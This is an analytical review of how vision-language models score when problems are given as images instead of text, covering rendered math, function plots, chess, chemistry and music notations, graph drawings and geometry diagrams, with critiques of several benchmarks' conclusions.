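The model transcribed the problem correctly in 133 of its 144 wrong answers, or 92.4%. But it also transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly, so if transcription errors had nothing to do with wrong answers, we would expect that share to be about 96.8%. The share is also lower than expected for the other three models, at 86.1% against 90.0% for InternVL3.5-1B, 91.7% against 93.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 95.7% against 97.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wrong answers are therefore more common on problems that the models transcribe incorrectly.

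Many of the 133 failures also have nothing to do with images. Qwen3-VL-8B fails 24.47% of MATH-500 even as text. At that rate it would fail about 118 of the 484 correctly transcribed problems, so the image accounts for only about 15 of the failures. It would fail about 4 of the 16 badly transcribed problems as text, but it fails 11 as images, about 7 more. On this rough count, correctly transcribed problems account for two-thirds of the gap, not 92%.

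That estimate assumes that the badly transcribed problems are no harder than the rest, which may be false, since long formulas are hard both to copy and to solve. It is also based on small numbers. It would be more useful to count only the problems that the model solves as text, because those are the ones where the image could have caused the failure.

A more basic objection is that a model may read less accurately while solving a problem than when asked to transcribe it. While transcribing, it can look back at the matching part of the image for each word it writes. Nothing forces it to go through the image word by word when it is looking for an answer, so it might miss a minus sign that it would have copied correctly. This reading mistake would count as access in Lau and colleagues' equation.

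Their own results lend this objection some support. With white letters on black in a square layout, Qwen3-VL-8B solves 62.40% of the problems directly from the image, 8.5 points fewer than with the standard image. When it works from its own transcription, its accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, to 74.00%. Changing the colours and layout doesn't make the mathematics harder. Either these changes disrupt the model's reading more when it is also solving the problem than when it is only transcribing, or its ability to apply its reasoning depends on how the text looks. The first explanation seems more natural, but the results are consistent with both.

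Some written solutions, however, show that the model read the problem correctly before it went wrong. One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers (a, b) satisfy a² + b² ≤ 25. From the image, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the condition down correctly but then said that b can take 7 values when a is 2, when it can take 9 (−4 to 4). Similar mistakes brought its total to 63 instead of 81. It solved the same problem correctly when given it as text. Lau and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their point, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

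Asking for a description and a solution in one reply also gives mixed results. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rises from 39.93% to 52.13%, slightly above its text score, while Qwen3-VL-8B's score barely changes, from 70.87% to 71.16%.

*VISTA-Bench* replaces the model's own transcription with one from separate text-recognition software, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 59.1% from the original questions, 56.0% from the transcriptions, and 52.3% from the images, so the software recovers 3.7 of the 6.8 points lost with images. For InternVL3.5-8B, it recovers 6.7 of 9.1. The researchers take this as support for their view that weak perception is the main cause of the gap, but they grant that the rest of it needs another explanation.

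But the improvement doesn't show that the software read anything the models could not. Lau and colleagues found an improvement just as clear when the models supplied the transcriptions themselves. Both teams found that converting an image to text raises accuracy, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Testing the *VISTA-Bench* questions with the models' own transcriptions would show how much of the improvement depends on better reading.

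### Do images make models skip their working?

*Reading, Not Thinking* proposes that images suppress the chain of thought. Its main evidence is that models reply more briefly to images. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies average 618 characters for text and 32 for images, and Pixtral-12B's average 115 and 23. (The appendix also gives 618 characters as the length of the correct solution to Marissa's problem, so one of the two figures may be an error.) This would be a simple explanation for the wrong answer of 12, since the problem takes several steps and the model skipped them all.

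The researchers also classified 4,195 wrong answers by type. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and people reviewed them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the share of formatting errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of reasoning errors and factual errors hardly changed. The researchers conclude that images only stop the models from writing out the steps and leave their knowledge and logic intact.

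That conclusion doesn't follow from the shares, because the total number of errors also changes. Qwen3-VL-8B fails about 85 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems when they are shown as text and about 914 when they are shown as images. If reasoning errors made up 20% of the failures in both cases, their number would rise more than tenfold, from 17 to 183, even though their share stayed the same.

The classification is also poorly suited to detecting misreading. If a model replies only "12", nobody can tell whether it misread a number or miscalculated. The classifier is instructed to use "calculation" for any error involving numbers, which makes it the obvious label for a bare wrong number, and to use the category for misread questions only rarely. Under these rules, we would expect more errors to be labelled "calculation" when replies get shorter, whatever caused the mistakes.

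The researchers describe their evidence as not fully causal, although training models on the models' own text-mode solutions also narrowed the gap between image and text. They add that annotators disagreed most over whether an error was one of fact or of reasoning.

Lau and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about length. Qwen3-VL-8B writes slightly more for images than for text, averaging 985.4 tokens versus 948.5. The other three models write between 2% and 5% less for images. Their performance gaps remain, and such small differences in length seem unlikely to cause them.

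Showing a problem as an image instead of text cuts Qwen3-VL-8B's replies to a twentieth of their length in *Reading, Not Thinking*, but doesn't change their length in Lau and colleagues' study. The prompts probably explain the difference. Lau and colleagues tell the model to reason step by step, and it does so for both versions. *Reading, Not Thinking* specifies only the answer format. Without an instruction to show its working, the model seems to work through a word problem given as text but answer quickly when the same words are in an image.

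If this is right, both claims about length can be true. Skipping the written steps would account for most of the 63-point gap on GSM8K, but not for the gaps of 5 to 11 points that Lau and colleagues find when the steps are there. The two teams used different problems, so the comparison is imperfect. *VISTA-Bench* offers a little more evidence. Asking for a chain of thought substantially improved InternVL3.5-8B's scores on rendered MMLU questions, but changed little for Qwen3-VL-8B. The missing experiment is to give Qwen3-VL-8B the GSM8K images again and ask it to reason step by step. *Reading, Not Thinking* recommends that users ask for this, but does not report testing the advice.

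## Do models do better with a notation than with the picture it stands for?

A model that transcribes an image of a word problem ends up with the same words it would have received as text. A picture of a chessboard contains no words to transcribe, so the model has to work out where the pieces are, which it could read directly from chess notation. The two main benchmarks that compare pictures with notations are IsoBench, from 2024, and SEAM, from August 2025.

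### Function plots and science figures

Over all 1,887 IsoBench problems, Fu and colleagues report average gaps between text and image scores of 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their text score for science covers only physics. Including chemistry raises GPT-4 Turbo's gap to about 19.7 points and Gemini's to about 16.7, and barely changes Claude's. Newer models have replaced all three, but the individual tasks still show how a large average gap can arise.

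Nearly half of the problems (896) are about functions. The model receives either a plot or a formula and has to determine whether the function is even, odd or neither, whether it is convex (bends upwards) or concave (bends downwards), or how many breakpoints it has. Another 150 are school physics and chemistry questions, where the text version replaces a figure with a written description.

| Accuracy (%), image → text | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Guessing |
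|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, odd or neither | 56.3 → 77.1 | 47.9 → 49.0 | 43.2 → 73.7 | 33.3 |
| Convex or concave | 74.8 → 65.6 | 54.3 → 85.2 | 49.6 → 91.4 | 50.0 |
| Number of breakpoints | 5.9 → 86.7 | 1.2 → 100.0 | 31.7 → 98.4 | 50.0 |
| Physics | 74.7 → 86.7 | 61.3 → 69.3 | 70.7 → 89.3 | 38.3 |
| Chemistry | 69.3 → 94.7 | 72.0 → 85.3 | 72.0 → 90.7 | 38.3 |

The text scores for functions come from formulas in LaTeX. Writing the formulas as program code instead changes these models' scores by up to 9.4 points.

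When counting breakpoints from images, GPT-4 Turbo got about 15 of the 256 plots right and Gemini got 3. Every function has either two or three breakpoints, in equal numbers, so a model that always answered "2" would score 50%. (LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, scored exactly 50.0%, presumably in this way.) But 50% isn't the guessing rate, because the prompt doesn't say that the answer must be 2 or 3. A consistent mistake can also push the score far below any guessing rate. For example, a model that counted the two ends of the line as breakpoints, which the prompt forbids, would answer 4 or 5 every time and score zero. Fu and colleagues saw models overlook breakpoints and make mistakes about the ends. In their printed example, the slope changes at −9.53, 1.47 and 5.16, and Claude reported two breakpoints, at 0 and at about 5.

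The text version of the breakpoint task only requires counting the lines of the formula, so the task is a poor measure of reasoning, but it greatly increases the average gap. Over all the function problems, the gap is about 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 37 for Gemini and 44 for Claude. Without the breakpoint task, the gaps fall to about 9, 13 and 35 points.

On convexity, GPT-4 Turbo did better from the plot than from the formula. A picture should help here, because a plot shows which way a curve bends, while a model has to analyse a formula term by term. But GPT-4 Turbo's text score is also oddly low, given that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older text-only model, scored 85.9% from the same formulas. The reversal is therefore due at least as much to weak performance on text as to good use of the plot.

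Claude's scores go the other way, with 91.4% from formulas and no better than a coin toss from plots. One of the functions, defined for positive x, is

f(x) = 0.31x − 1.73 log x + 1.13|x| − 0.63.

The curve falls until x is about 1.2 and then rises, and its slope increases throughout, so it is convex. When shown the plot, Claude called the curve concave and said it always rises, but more and more slowly, which no part of the real curve does. This looks like a failure of perception, but the prompt asks for the answer first, so Claude may have picked "concave" and then described a curve to match.

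Claude answered correctly from the formula, but its reasons were wrong. It wrote that −1.73 log x is concave and that the |x| term makes the whole function convex. But −log x is convex, and |x| is a straight line when x is positive. Fu and colleagues still present this reply as an example of correct reasoning. A high text score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned well about the text.

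The science gaps range from 8 to 25 points. Each subject has only 75 questions, so Gemini's 8-point gap in physics amounts to six questions. Some of the written descriptions also include counts that the model would otherwise have had to work out from the figure.

Fu and colleagues suggest that visual tokens summarize an image too coarsely for reading plots. This could explain the miscounted breakpoints, but it's less convincing for convexity, because even a coarse summary should capture the overall bend of a smooth curve. Fu and colleagues also noticed that models gave shorter replies to images and sometimes skipped the reasoning, and *Reading, Not Thinking* later found the same with rendered text.

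### Boards, molecules and scores

SEAM has 16 tasks with 200 four-option questions each, 3,200 in all, divided equally between chess, chemistry, music and graphs. Tang and colleagues gave them to 21 models and asked for step-by-step reasoning in every condition. Three of the domains use specialist notations:

- FEN is the chess string that lists the pieces row by row, with digits for runs of empty squares, as in "r2qk2r".
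- SMILES describes a molecule as a string of atoms. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is "CC(=O)O". This is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, and the brackets hold a side branch, an oxygen attached by a double bond. The reader has to infer the hydrogens. Matching digits mark where a ring closes, and small letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, so benzene is "c1ccccc1".
- ABC writes music with letters for notes. An example in *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) has the melody "E F G A | A G F E |", where the upright strokes separate the bars. Short header lines give the key (C), the metre (4/4) and the standard note length (a quarter note).

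In chess, models identify which piece attacks two others at once, which move is legal, which move is best or how far ahead one side is. In chemistry, they count carbon or hydrogen atoms, calculate a molecule's weight or choose its description. In music, they count the bars or how often a given note occurs, name the form of the piece or find the bar with a certain dotted rhythm.

| Accuracy (%), image → text | Chess | Chemistry | Music |
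|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6 → 71.0 | 75.8 → 91.0 | 34.3 → 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.8 → 80.6 | 85.1 → 94.5 | 34.8 → 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.6 → 54.2 | 55.9 → 57.5 | 34.1 → 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 → 29.5 | 44.3 → 29.6 | 26.0 → 28.2 |

In chess, neither format wins consistently. GPT-5 scored 3.6 points higher from the picture than from FEN, a difference of about 29 questions out of 800, which could be chance. At least 12 of the 21 models did better from the picture, but all five Claude models did better from FEN. We might expect mixed results, because each format makes a different part of the task easier. A rook's path up the board is a straight column in the picture, but following it in FEN means unpacking the digits in every row to find the matching square. FEN names every piece, though, while a model working from the picture has to recognise them. Tang and colleagues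 print coordinates on each board and flip the board when Black is to move, so a reader can tell whose turn it is.

In the SEAM paper's chemistry results, 19 of the 21 models did better from SMILES than from the drawing, although Tang and colleagues write that in chess and chemistry models often do as well or slightly better from images. The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B, are small models that scored 29.6% and 21.9% from SMILES, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The scores from SMILES and from the drawing are close for several of the larger open models but further apart for the strong models. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower from the drawing, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19 points lower.

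All 21 models did better with ABC notation than with sheet music, and GPT-5's gap of 46 points is the largest in these three domains. GPT-5 scored 34.3% on the images, not far above guessing, and the best image score, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only 40.9%. Two of the four music tasks are much easier as text. To count the Gs in a piece, a model can count letters in ABC, but in sheet music it must judge the height of every note against five thin lines.

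The images may also be too small, since each fits a piece of 24 to 48 bars into 600 by 600 pixels. If a piece takes up eight lines of music, each line gets 75 pixels, including the space around it, and the lines of the staff are only a few pixels apart. Tang and colleagues found that changing the resolution had little effect, but they tested this only on chessboards and with Qwen2.5 models. Human scores on the same images would show how much of the 46 points comes from illegible music.

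### When the tokenizer splits a notation badly

Text can lose to a picture partly because reading text has its own pitfalls. A tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, and the merged pieces may mean nothing in a specialist notation. Tang and colleagues give the example of this molecule:

`Nc1nccc(Oc2cc(F)ccc2F)c1I`

The molecule has 11 carbon atoms, each written as a lowercase "c" in the string. The tokenizer of Qwen2.5-VL-72B turns "ccc" into one token and "cc" into another, and joins the last "c" to the bracket before it. The backbone therefore gets one vector for "ccc" instead of three letters it could count. The model counted 7 carbons when given the string, but when given the drawing, it recognised a six-carbon ring and a five-carbon ring and correctly answered 11.

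FEN has the same problem, because two neighbouring white pawns, written "PP", can become a single token. ABC is less affected, probably because its punctuation separates the notes.

This makes the text score a less reliable measure of how well a model reasons once it has the facts. If the model misreads both the image and the text, the gap between its scores shows only the difference in how much each misreading lowers them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, has a small gap in chess but fails more than 40% of the time in both formats.

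Tang and colleagues argue that the text advantage is smaller in domains where tokenizers split the notation more badly. Chess and music fit this pattern. Chemistry doesn't, at least for the strong models, which do much better from SMILES than from images even though tokenizers split SMILES badly. But the researchers examined the tokenizers of open models, and the closed models may split SMILES differently.

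They also tested the idea directly by rerunning the chess questions on Qwen2.5-VL-72B with every piece in FEN as its own token. Accuracy went from 0.542 to 0.540, a difference of one or two questions. The model had learned what "PP" means as one token and had seen far fewer examples of two separate "P" tokens in a row, so this result doesn't show that tokenization is harmless. The researchers suspect that the cleaner split helped about as much as the unfamiliar input hurt. Separating the two effects would require training the model on the new split before testing it.

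Some further evidence suggests that tokenization matters little in chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compares FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a board laid out in text characters, which avoids most of the merging. Before any chess training, a Qwen2.5 model scored about the same with all three. But this may only reflect poor play, since a model that plays badly enough will score about the same in any format.

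The choice of notation matters for molecules. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, 2026) tested GPT-5 on finding shortest paths through molecules. It got 82.7% right from systematic chemical names, 92.2% from SMILES and 98.5% from MolJSON, a new format that spells out the molecule as an explicit graph. This 16-point spread between text formats is about as large as GPT-5's gap between SMILES and drawings in SEAM. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a gap of this size need not come from images as such. The reader has to reconstruct some of the bonds from SMILES, much as they have to find the atoms in a drawing.

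### How often the two answers match

GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions of 62.7% of the SEAM questions, and only GPT-5-mini did better, at 63.0%. Some of these matches would happen even if the two answers were unrelated. Tang and colleagues compute their chance baseline for a model that is equally accurate on both versions. For accuracies p and q that differ, the same reasoning gives

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3.

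GPT-5 scored 80.4% from text and 63.2% from images over all four domains, so the formula gives a chance baseline of 0.804 × 0.632 + 0.196 × 0.368/3, or 53.2%. Its actual agreement is 9.5 points higher. For Claude Opus 4.1, the baseline is 50.2% and the actual agreement is 57.5%. Perfect agreement isn't possible when the accuracies differ. GPT-5's gap of 17.2 points limits its agreement to 82.8%, and its actual agreement is about a third of the way from chance to that limit.

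We can also estimate the four cells that matter for finding causes. Suppose that when GPT-5 gets both versions wrong, it picks the same wrong option a third of the time, as it would by chance. The published figures then imply roughly this split:

| Share of SEAM questions (%) | GPT-5, estimated | If the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 58 | 51 |
| Only text right | 22 | 30 |
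| Only image right | 5 | 12 |
| Neither right | 14 | 7 |

If wrong answers match more often than that, the "only image right" share is larger, up to about 10%.

Randomness in the model's replies probably explains only part of the disagreement. When GPT-5 received the text alone and then the text with the image, its answers matched 87.6% of the time.

Tang and colleagues see low agreement as a sign that models lack a single way of reasoning that works for both formats. They note that a model could in principle translate every picture into notation and answer consistently, even if it answered badly. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of GPT-5's difficulty comes from how it handles the picture. If hard reasoning caused most of the failures, GPT-5 would tend to fail the same questions in both formats, and agreement would be well above chance. Instead, a question that is hard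 as a picture is often easy as text. The model could be failing to extract the details from the picture or failing to reason with them, and agreement figures can't distinguish the two.

### Tests from 2026

*MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026), a newer music benchmark, finds the same gap with longer pieces and harder questions. It uses complete piano works and orchestral excerpts, and most of its questions are open-ended, so guessing rarely succeeds. On the 180 questions that require the score, GPT-5.6 Sol got 51.7% right from ABC and 27.2% from page images. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 got 31.7% and 15.0%, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus did about equally badly from both, at 11.7% and 12.2%. Given only the composer and title, GPT-5.6 Sol got 5.0%, so it wasn't simply recalling facts about famous pieces.

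The result reverses when the question is about the whole piece. Asked for the composer or title, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.3% from images and 35.4% from ABC, while Muse Spark scored 79.2% from images and 54.2% from ABC. Muse Spark also did better from images on questions about key and style, although GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Each of these sets has only 48 questions, but differences of more than 20 points are hard to dismiss. A model may recognise a piece from its general look on the page without placing every note correctly, but it can't answer a question about a particular bar that way.

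In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model on up to three million chess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board. The model never received the position in notation, but it was right on 56.0% of 10,000 new puzzles, compared with 5.5% for random legal moves. This shows that a network can learn to choose good moves from the picture alone, though it doesn't explain how VLMs fail, because the model isn't a VLM that answers in words.

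## Can models solve graph problems from a drawing as well as from a list of edges?

The largest gap between a model's accuracy on text and on images in the SEAM benchmark is on graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, and the lines between them, called edges, like a map of four cities and the roads between them. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 97.4% of the graph questions correctly from text and 39.4% from drawings. The size of such a gap depends a good deal on how the text lists the edges and how the drawing arranges the nodes.

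### One map in four forms

That map has roads A–C, B–C and B–D. If we add a fourth road straight down the left side from A to D and give every road a travel time in minutes, we can ask for the quickest way from A to D.

As an edge list, the map is "A–C 2, B–C 1, B–D 3, A–D 9". As an adjacency matrix, with 0 for no road, it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
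| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models usually get only the numbers, so they have to count along a row to match the third entry to C. In a story, the same facts appear as sentences, such as "The drive from A to C takes 2 minutes."

The drawing has features that none of these texts has. Its two diagonal roads cross, and a number printed near the crossing could belong to either road. The nodes also have positions, which don't affect the answer but can mislead by making the slow road from A to D look like the obvious choice.

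A solver has to list the roads, find the possible routes, add up the times and pick the smallest total. The direct route takes 9 minutes and the route through C and B takes 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, so the answer is 6. Suppose the model follows the road from A to C but turns off at the crossing and ends up at B. It then lists "A–B 2" instead of "A–C 2", and although it does every later step correctly, it finds a route through B that takes 2 + 3 = 5 minutes and answers 5.

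Some misreadings matter less. If the model overlooked the road from A to D, it would still answer 6. Overlooking a road usually changes a count of all the routes, but it often doesn't affect whether two cities are connected.

### The text format matters too

Fu and colleagues included three graph tasks in IsoBench, with 128 problems each, and gave every problem as an image, a matrix and a story. The connectivity task is to decide whether a route exists between two nodes. The maximum flow task is to find how much can flow from one node to another if the edges are pipes of limited capacity. The isomorphism task is to decide whether two graphs have the same connections, ignoring the names of the nodes.

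| Accuracy (%), image / matrix / story | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 75.8 / 80.5 / 95.1 | 50.8 / 50.0 / 75.0 | 53.1 / 82.0 / 94.5 | 50.0 |
| Maximum flow | 36.7 / 32.8 / 56.3 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 19.5 | 12.5 / 56.3 / 73.4 | about 4 |
| Isomorphism | 50.0 / 62.5 / 57.0 | 46.9 / 47.7 / 36.7 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 53.1 | 50.0 |

On maximum flow, Claude 3 Opus scored 43.8 points lower from the image than from the matrix, and 60.9 points lower than from the story. GPT-4 Turbo solved about five more problems from the image than from the matrix, but scored 19.6 points lower from the image than from the story. Its two text scores differ by 23.5 points, so the choice of text format affected its score more than the choice between text and image. Text format also mattered for Gemini on connectivity, where it scored at about chance from both the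 image and the matrix and did better only from the story.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini did about as well with drawings as with matrices, so a test that used only matrices would not have shown that they do better with stories. A story may be easier because it names both ends of an edge in one sentence. Fu and colleagues also point to earlier findings that language models do better with formats that were common in their training data.

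The isomorphism scores are weak evidence about images. Only GPT-4 Turbo, when given the matrix, did clearly better than guessing, so the gaps on this task are small mostly because the other models couldn't do it in any format.

### Small graphs, large gaps

Tang and colleagues used graphs with six to nine nodes and gave the text version as a matrix. The four tasks were to find a cycle (a route that returns to its start), count the routes between two nodes, pick out a valid route, and list the nodes in the order that a search spreading outwards from one node reaches them. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

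| Accuracy on SEAM graphs (%) | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 41.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 76.8 | 52.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.7 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.1 | 68.4 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0 | 30.7 | 3.3 |

Of the 21 models, 19 did better from text, and the two exceptions scored close to guessing on both versions.

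GPT-5's gap of 10.7 points probably understates the difference between its performance from text and from the drawing. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all scored between 76% and 80% from the matrix, which is oddly similar for models of such different sizes, and all three reached at least 99% when also given the drawing. Claude scored 97.4% from the matrix, so it contains enough information to answer nearly every question. Something about the text prompts, perhaps in just one of the four tasks, seems to have lowered the GPT-5 models' scores by about 20 points. If GPT-5 had matched Claude on text, its gap would have been 29 points.

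Tang and colleagues blame the large gap partly on the way vision encoders divide an image into patches. They report severe hallucinations about the edges and nodes that meet at a crossing when a patch border falls near it. The evidence is weak because they show one detailed example and don't compare how often errors occur near borders and elsewhere. Their graph images are 400 pixels wide, and with patches of 14 pixels, as in Qwen2.5-VL, no point is more than 7 pixels from a vertical border. Nearly every crossing is therefore near a border, including those that models read correctly.

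Shifting the same drawing a few pixels sideways would be an easy test of the idea, because it moves the cuts and changes nothing else. Tang and colleagues altered some of their other images, but not the graphs. In a different mistake, Gemma 3 12B counted four routes between two nodes instead of two because it included edges that weren't in the drawing. Tang and colleagues explain this one differently, suggesting that models may fill in connections between nodes that are close together.

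Other studies agree that edges are the weak point. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VisionGraph*, built the first benchmark of drawn graph problems, with eight tasks. According to the survey by Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Meets Graphs*, untrained models mostly failed there by missing nodes or attaching edges to the wrong ones. The survey also describes a study of policy diagrams in which models identified the nodes fairly reliably but had trouble with the edges, especially their direction. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL 8B could recover facts about the nodes of small diagrams but were near chance on which nodes an edge joined. (The information might still be there in a form that such a classifier can't pick up.)

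### When the drawing wins

In *GITA*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared text with drawings on seven graph tasks. They first tested GPT-4 Turbo on text and its vision version, GPT-4V, on drawings, without further training. They then trained two related 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna on text and LLaVA on drawings. Finally, they trained LLaVA on drawings of the same graphs in six layouts.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, text | GPT-4V, drawing | Trained, text | Trained, one layout | Trained, six layouts |
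|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 49.5 | 63.3 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| Bipartite matching | 42.1 | 46.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Connectivity | 76.7 | 57.8 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| Shortest path | 35.4 | 4.9 | 26.0 | 5.7 | 76.6 |
| Hamilton path | 47.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 1.1 | 70.7 |
| Topological sort | 19.6 | 5.3 | 34.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Maximum flow | 6.9 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Without training, accuracy was higher with the drawing than with the list of edges on two tasks. The first is to decide whether the graph contains a cycle, which is visible in a drawing as a closed loop but has to be traced through a list. The second, bipartite matching, is to make as many pairs as possible between two groups, such as workers and jobs. The drawing's lead on cycles is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo was only guessing from text. After training, the lead on both tasks shrank to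 a point or two.

The last two columns are more surprising. Training on six layouts raised the shortest-path score from 5.7% to 76.6%, about 50 points above the model trained on text. Wei and colleagues give an example of an error the model made before this training. The shortest route went from node 4 through node 6 to node 0, with a length of 1 + 2 = 3, but it looked roundabout. The model chose a route through node 2 that looked direct but had a length of 1 + 3 = 4. It had apparently judged length by eye and ignored the numbers, the same mistake that would put a reader of the four-city map on the 9-minute road. When the same graph appears in several layouts, distance on the page stops predicting the answer, so training favors other ways of finding the route.

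Wei and colleagues say that they also trained the vision encoder in the layout experiment, but the one-layout scores are identical to those from an earlier run in which the encoder was frozen. The comparison may therefore reflect both the varied layouts and the encoder training. Training the encoder can't be the whole explanation, though, because the shortest-path score stayed between 5.5% and 6.6% when they varied the node shapes, outlines or line thickness instead of the layout.

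This also doesn't show that drawings suit shortest paths better than text does, because the text model got no comparable variety, such as the same edges in shuffled order or with the nodes renamed, which might have raised its score too. Even with six layouts, the model given drawings scored far below the text model on topological sort, which requires ordering the nodes so that every arrow points forwards.

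Models that haven't had such training remain sensitive to layout. *VisGraphVar* (2024) generates graph images in many styles, and Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy varies greatly with the layout and with flaws such as overlapping nodes. But a new layout changes the crossings, distances and label positions together, so these results don't show how much crossings alone reduce accuracy. A test of that would compare drawings of the same graph with and without crossings, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

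### Taking away the lines

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) put each edge of a graph on its own card instead of drawing it as a line. They showed the model a grid of up to 16 cards and asked it to find the route between two nodes with the lowest total weight. The right route always had three edges, so extra cards only added distractors.

| Accuracy with 16 edges (%) | Image | Text |
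|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.00 | 27.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.50 | 45.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.25 | 43.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.50 | 71.25 |

When the cards were shown one at a time, all four models read all 16,000 correctly. With four cards in the grid, they found the right route at least 94% of the time. At 16 cards, both Gemma models scored about 30 points lower from the image than from text, even though there were no lines to follow and no crossings, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 11 points higher from the image.

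The Gemma results fit the access account but don't rule out misreading, because a model that can read one card may still mix up the numbers on 16. Dai and colleagues report the same pattern in a stricter test that asked about single edges while showing the model the whole grid. But answering about one edge at a time is easier than tracking all of them while looking for a route. The low text scores also show that most of these small models would struggle with the problem in any form.

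### What happens as graphs grow

The newest results are from *Seeing vs. Counting*, in which Liu (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and other models, mainly on grids of labelled nodes with some edges between neighbours missing. None of the edges cross. The models had to give exact counts, such as the number of routes from one corner to the opposite corner that visit no node twice. One drawing with 20 nodes has 200 such routes.

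On grids of 9 to 36 nodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low thinking setting listed every edge correctly in 88% of the drawings. It gave 144 wrong answers in the main set of questions, which also includes other kinds of diagram. In 115 of these, it read the diagram perfectly but then miscounted. It also got the other 29 questions wrong when given exact text. Replacing the image with text changed accuracy by a few points at most.

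That gap is much smaller than in SEAM, but the model isn't the only difference. Liu's prompt requires the model to write out the edges before answering, so it counts from text. Regular grids are also easier to read than drawings with many crossing lines. Even here, Gemma 4 31B, with thinking turned off, misread the drawing in more than 40% of the graph questions.

The gap returns on larger grids. With 49 to 100 nodes, the answers are too big to count step by step, so Liu let Gemini 3.8 Flash write a program. Its programs solved 57 of 60 problems when it was given the exact list of edges, but 6 when it had to read the edges from the drawing.

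The model hadn't become much worse at seeing any one edge. In a single reading of 24 large grids, it missed 44 of 2,777 edges, or 1.6%. If a model misreads each edge with probability ε, independently of the others, it reads all m edges correctly with probability

(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If a model misreads 1.6% of edges and its mistakes are independent, it has an 85% chance of reading every edge correctly in a graph with 10 edges, but only a 16% chance in one with 116, the average in these grids. The model actually read 13 of the 24 grids (54%) without error, because its mistakes tended to fall in the same drawings. Of the 44 edges it missed, 38 were horizontal. When Liu turned the image by 90 degrees, the model missed the edges that had become horizontal.

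Asking the model to read the same image again therefore helped little, because it tended to miss the same edges. On 96 new grids, two readings of the upright image produced 57 perfect edge lists, while one reading of the upright image and one of a rotated copy produced 86. In both cases, when the readings disagreed about an edge, the model looked at a close-up of the two nodes to decide. With the lists from the rotated copies, its programs solved 195 of 240 problems, compared with 53 when it read the drawing once and 216 when it had the exact edges. On these large grids, most of the gap between drawings and edge lists came from misread edges, as the perception account predicts.

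## How much of a geometry problem can models read from the diagram?

In the graph experiments, the edges were either all in the drawing or all in the text. School geometry problems usually split the facts between a diagram and text, and many facts appear in both, so a model can solve such a problem while hardly using the diagram. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *MathVerse* by moving facts from the text into the diagram in stages.

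Their benchmark has 2,612 high-school problems, of which 1,746 are in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 about functions. Apart from the question itself, annotators sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information:

- Descriptive information is what a reader sees at a glance in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains and which points lie on which lines.
- Implicit properties take a closer look, such as two lines being parallel or two triangles being congruent.
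- Essential conditions are the measurements or formulas that the solver needs and can't get from the original diagram, such as an angle of 45 degrees.

### One problem in six versions

The *MathVerse* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool, shows the benchmark's first problem. In triangle ABC, angle A is 80° and angle B is 60°. Point D is on AB, E is on AC, and DE is parallel to BC. The task is to find angle CED, and the options are 40°, 60°, 120° and 140°. Angle C is 180 − 80 − 60 = 40°. Because DE is parallel to BC, angle AED is also 40°. Angles AED and CED form a straight line, so angle CED is 180 − 40 = 140°.

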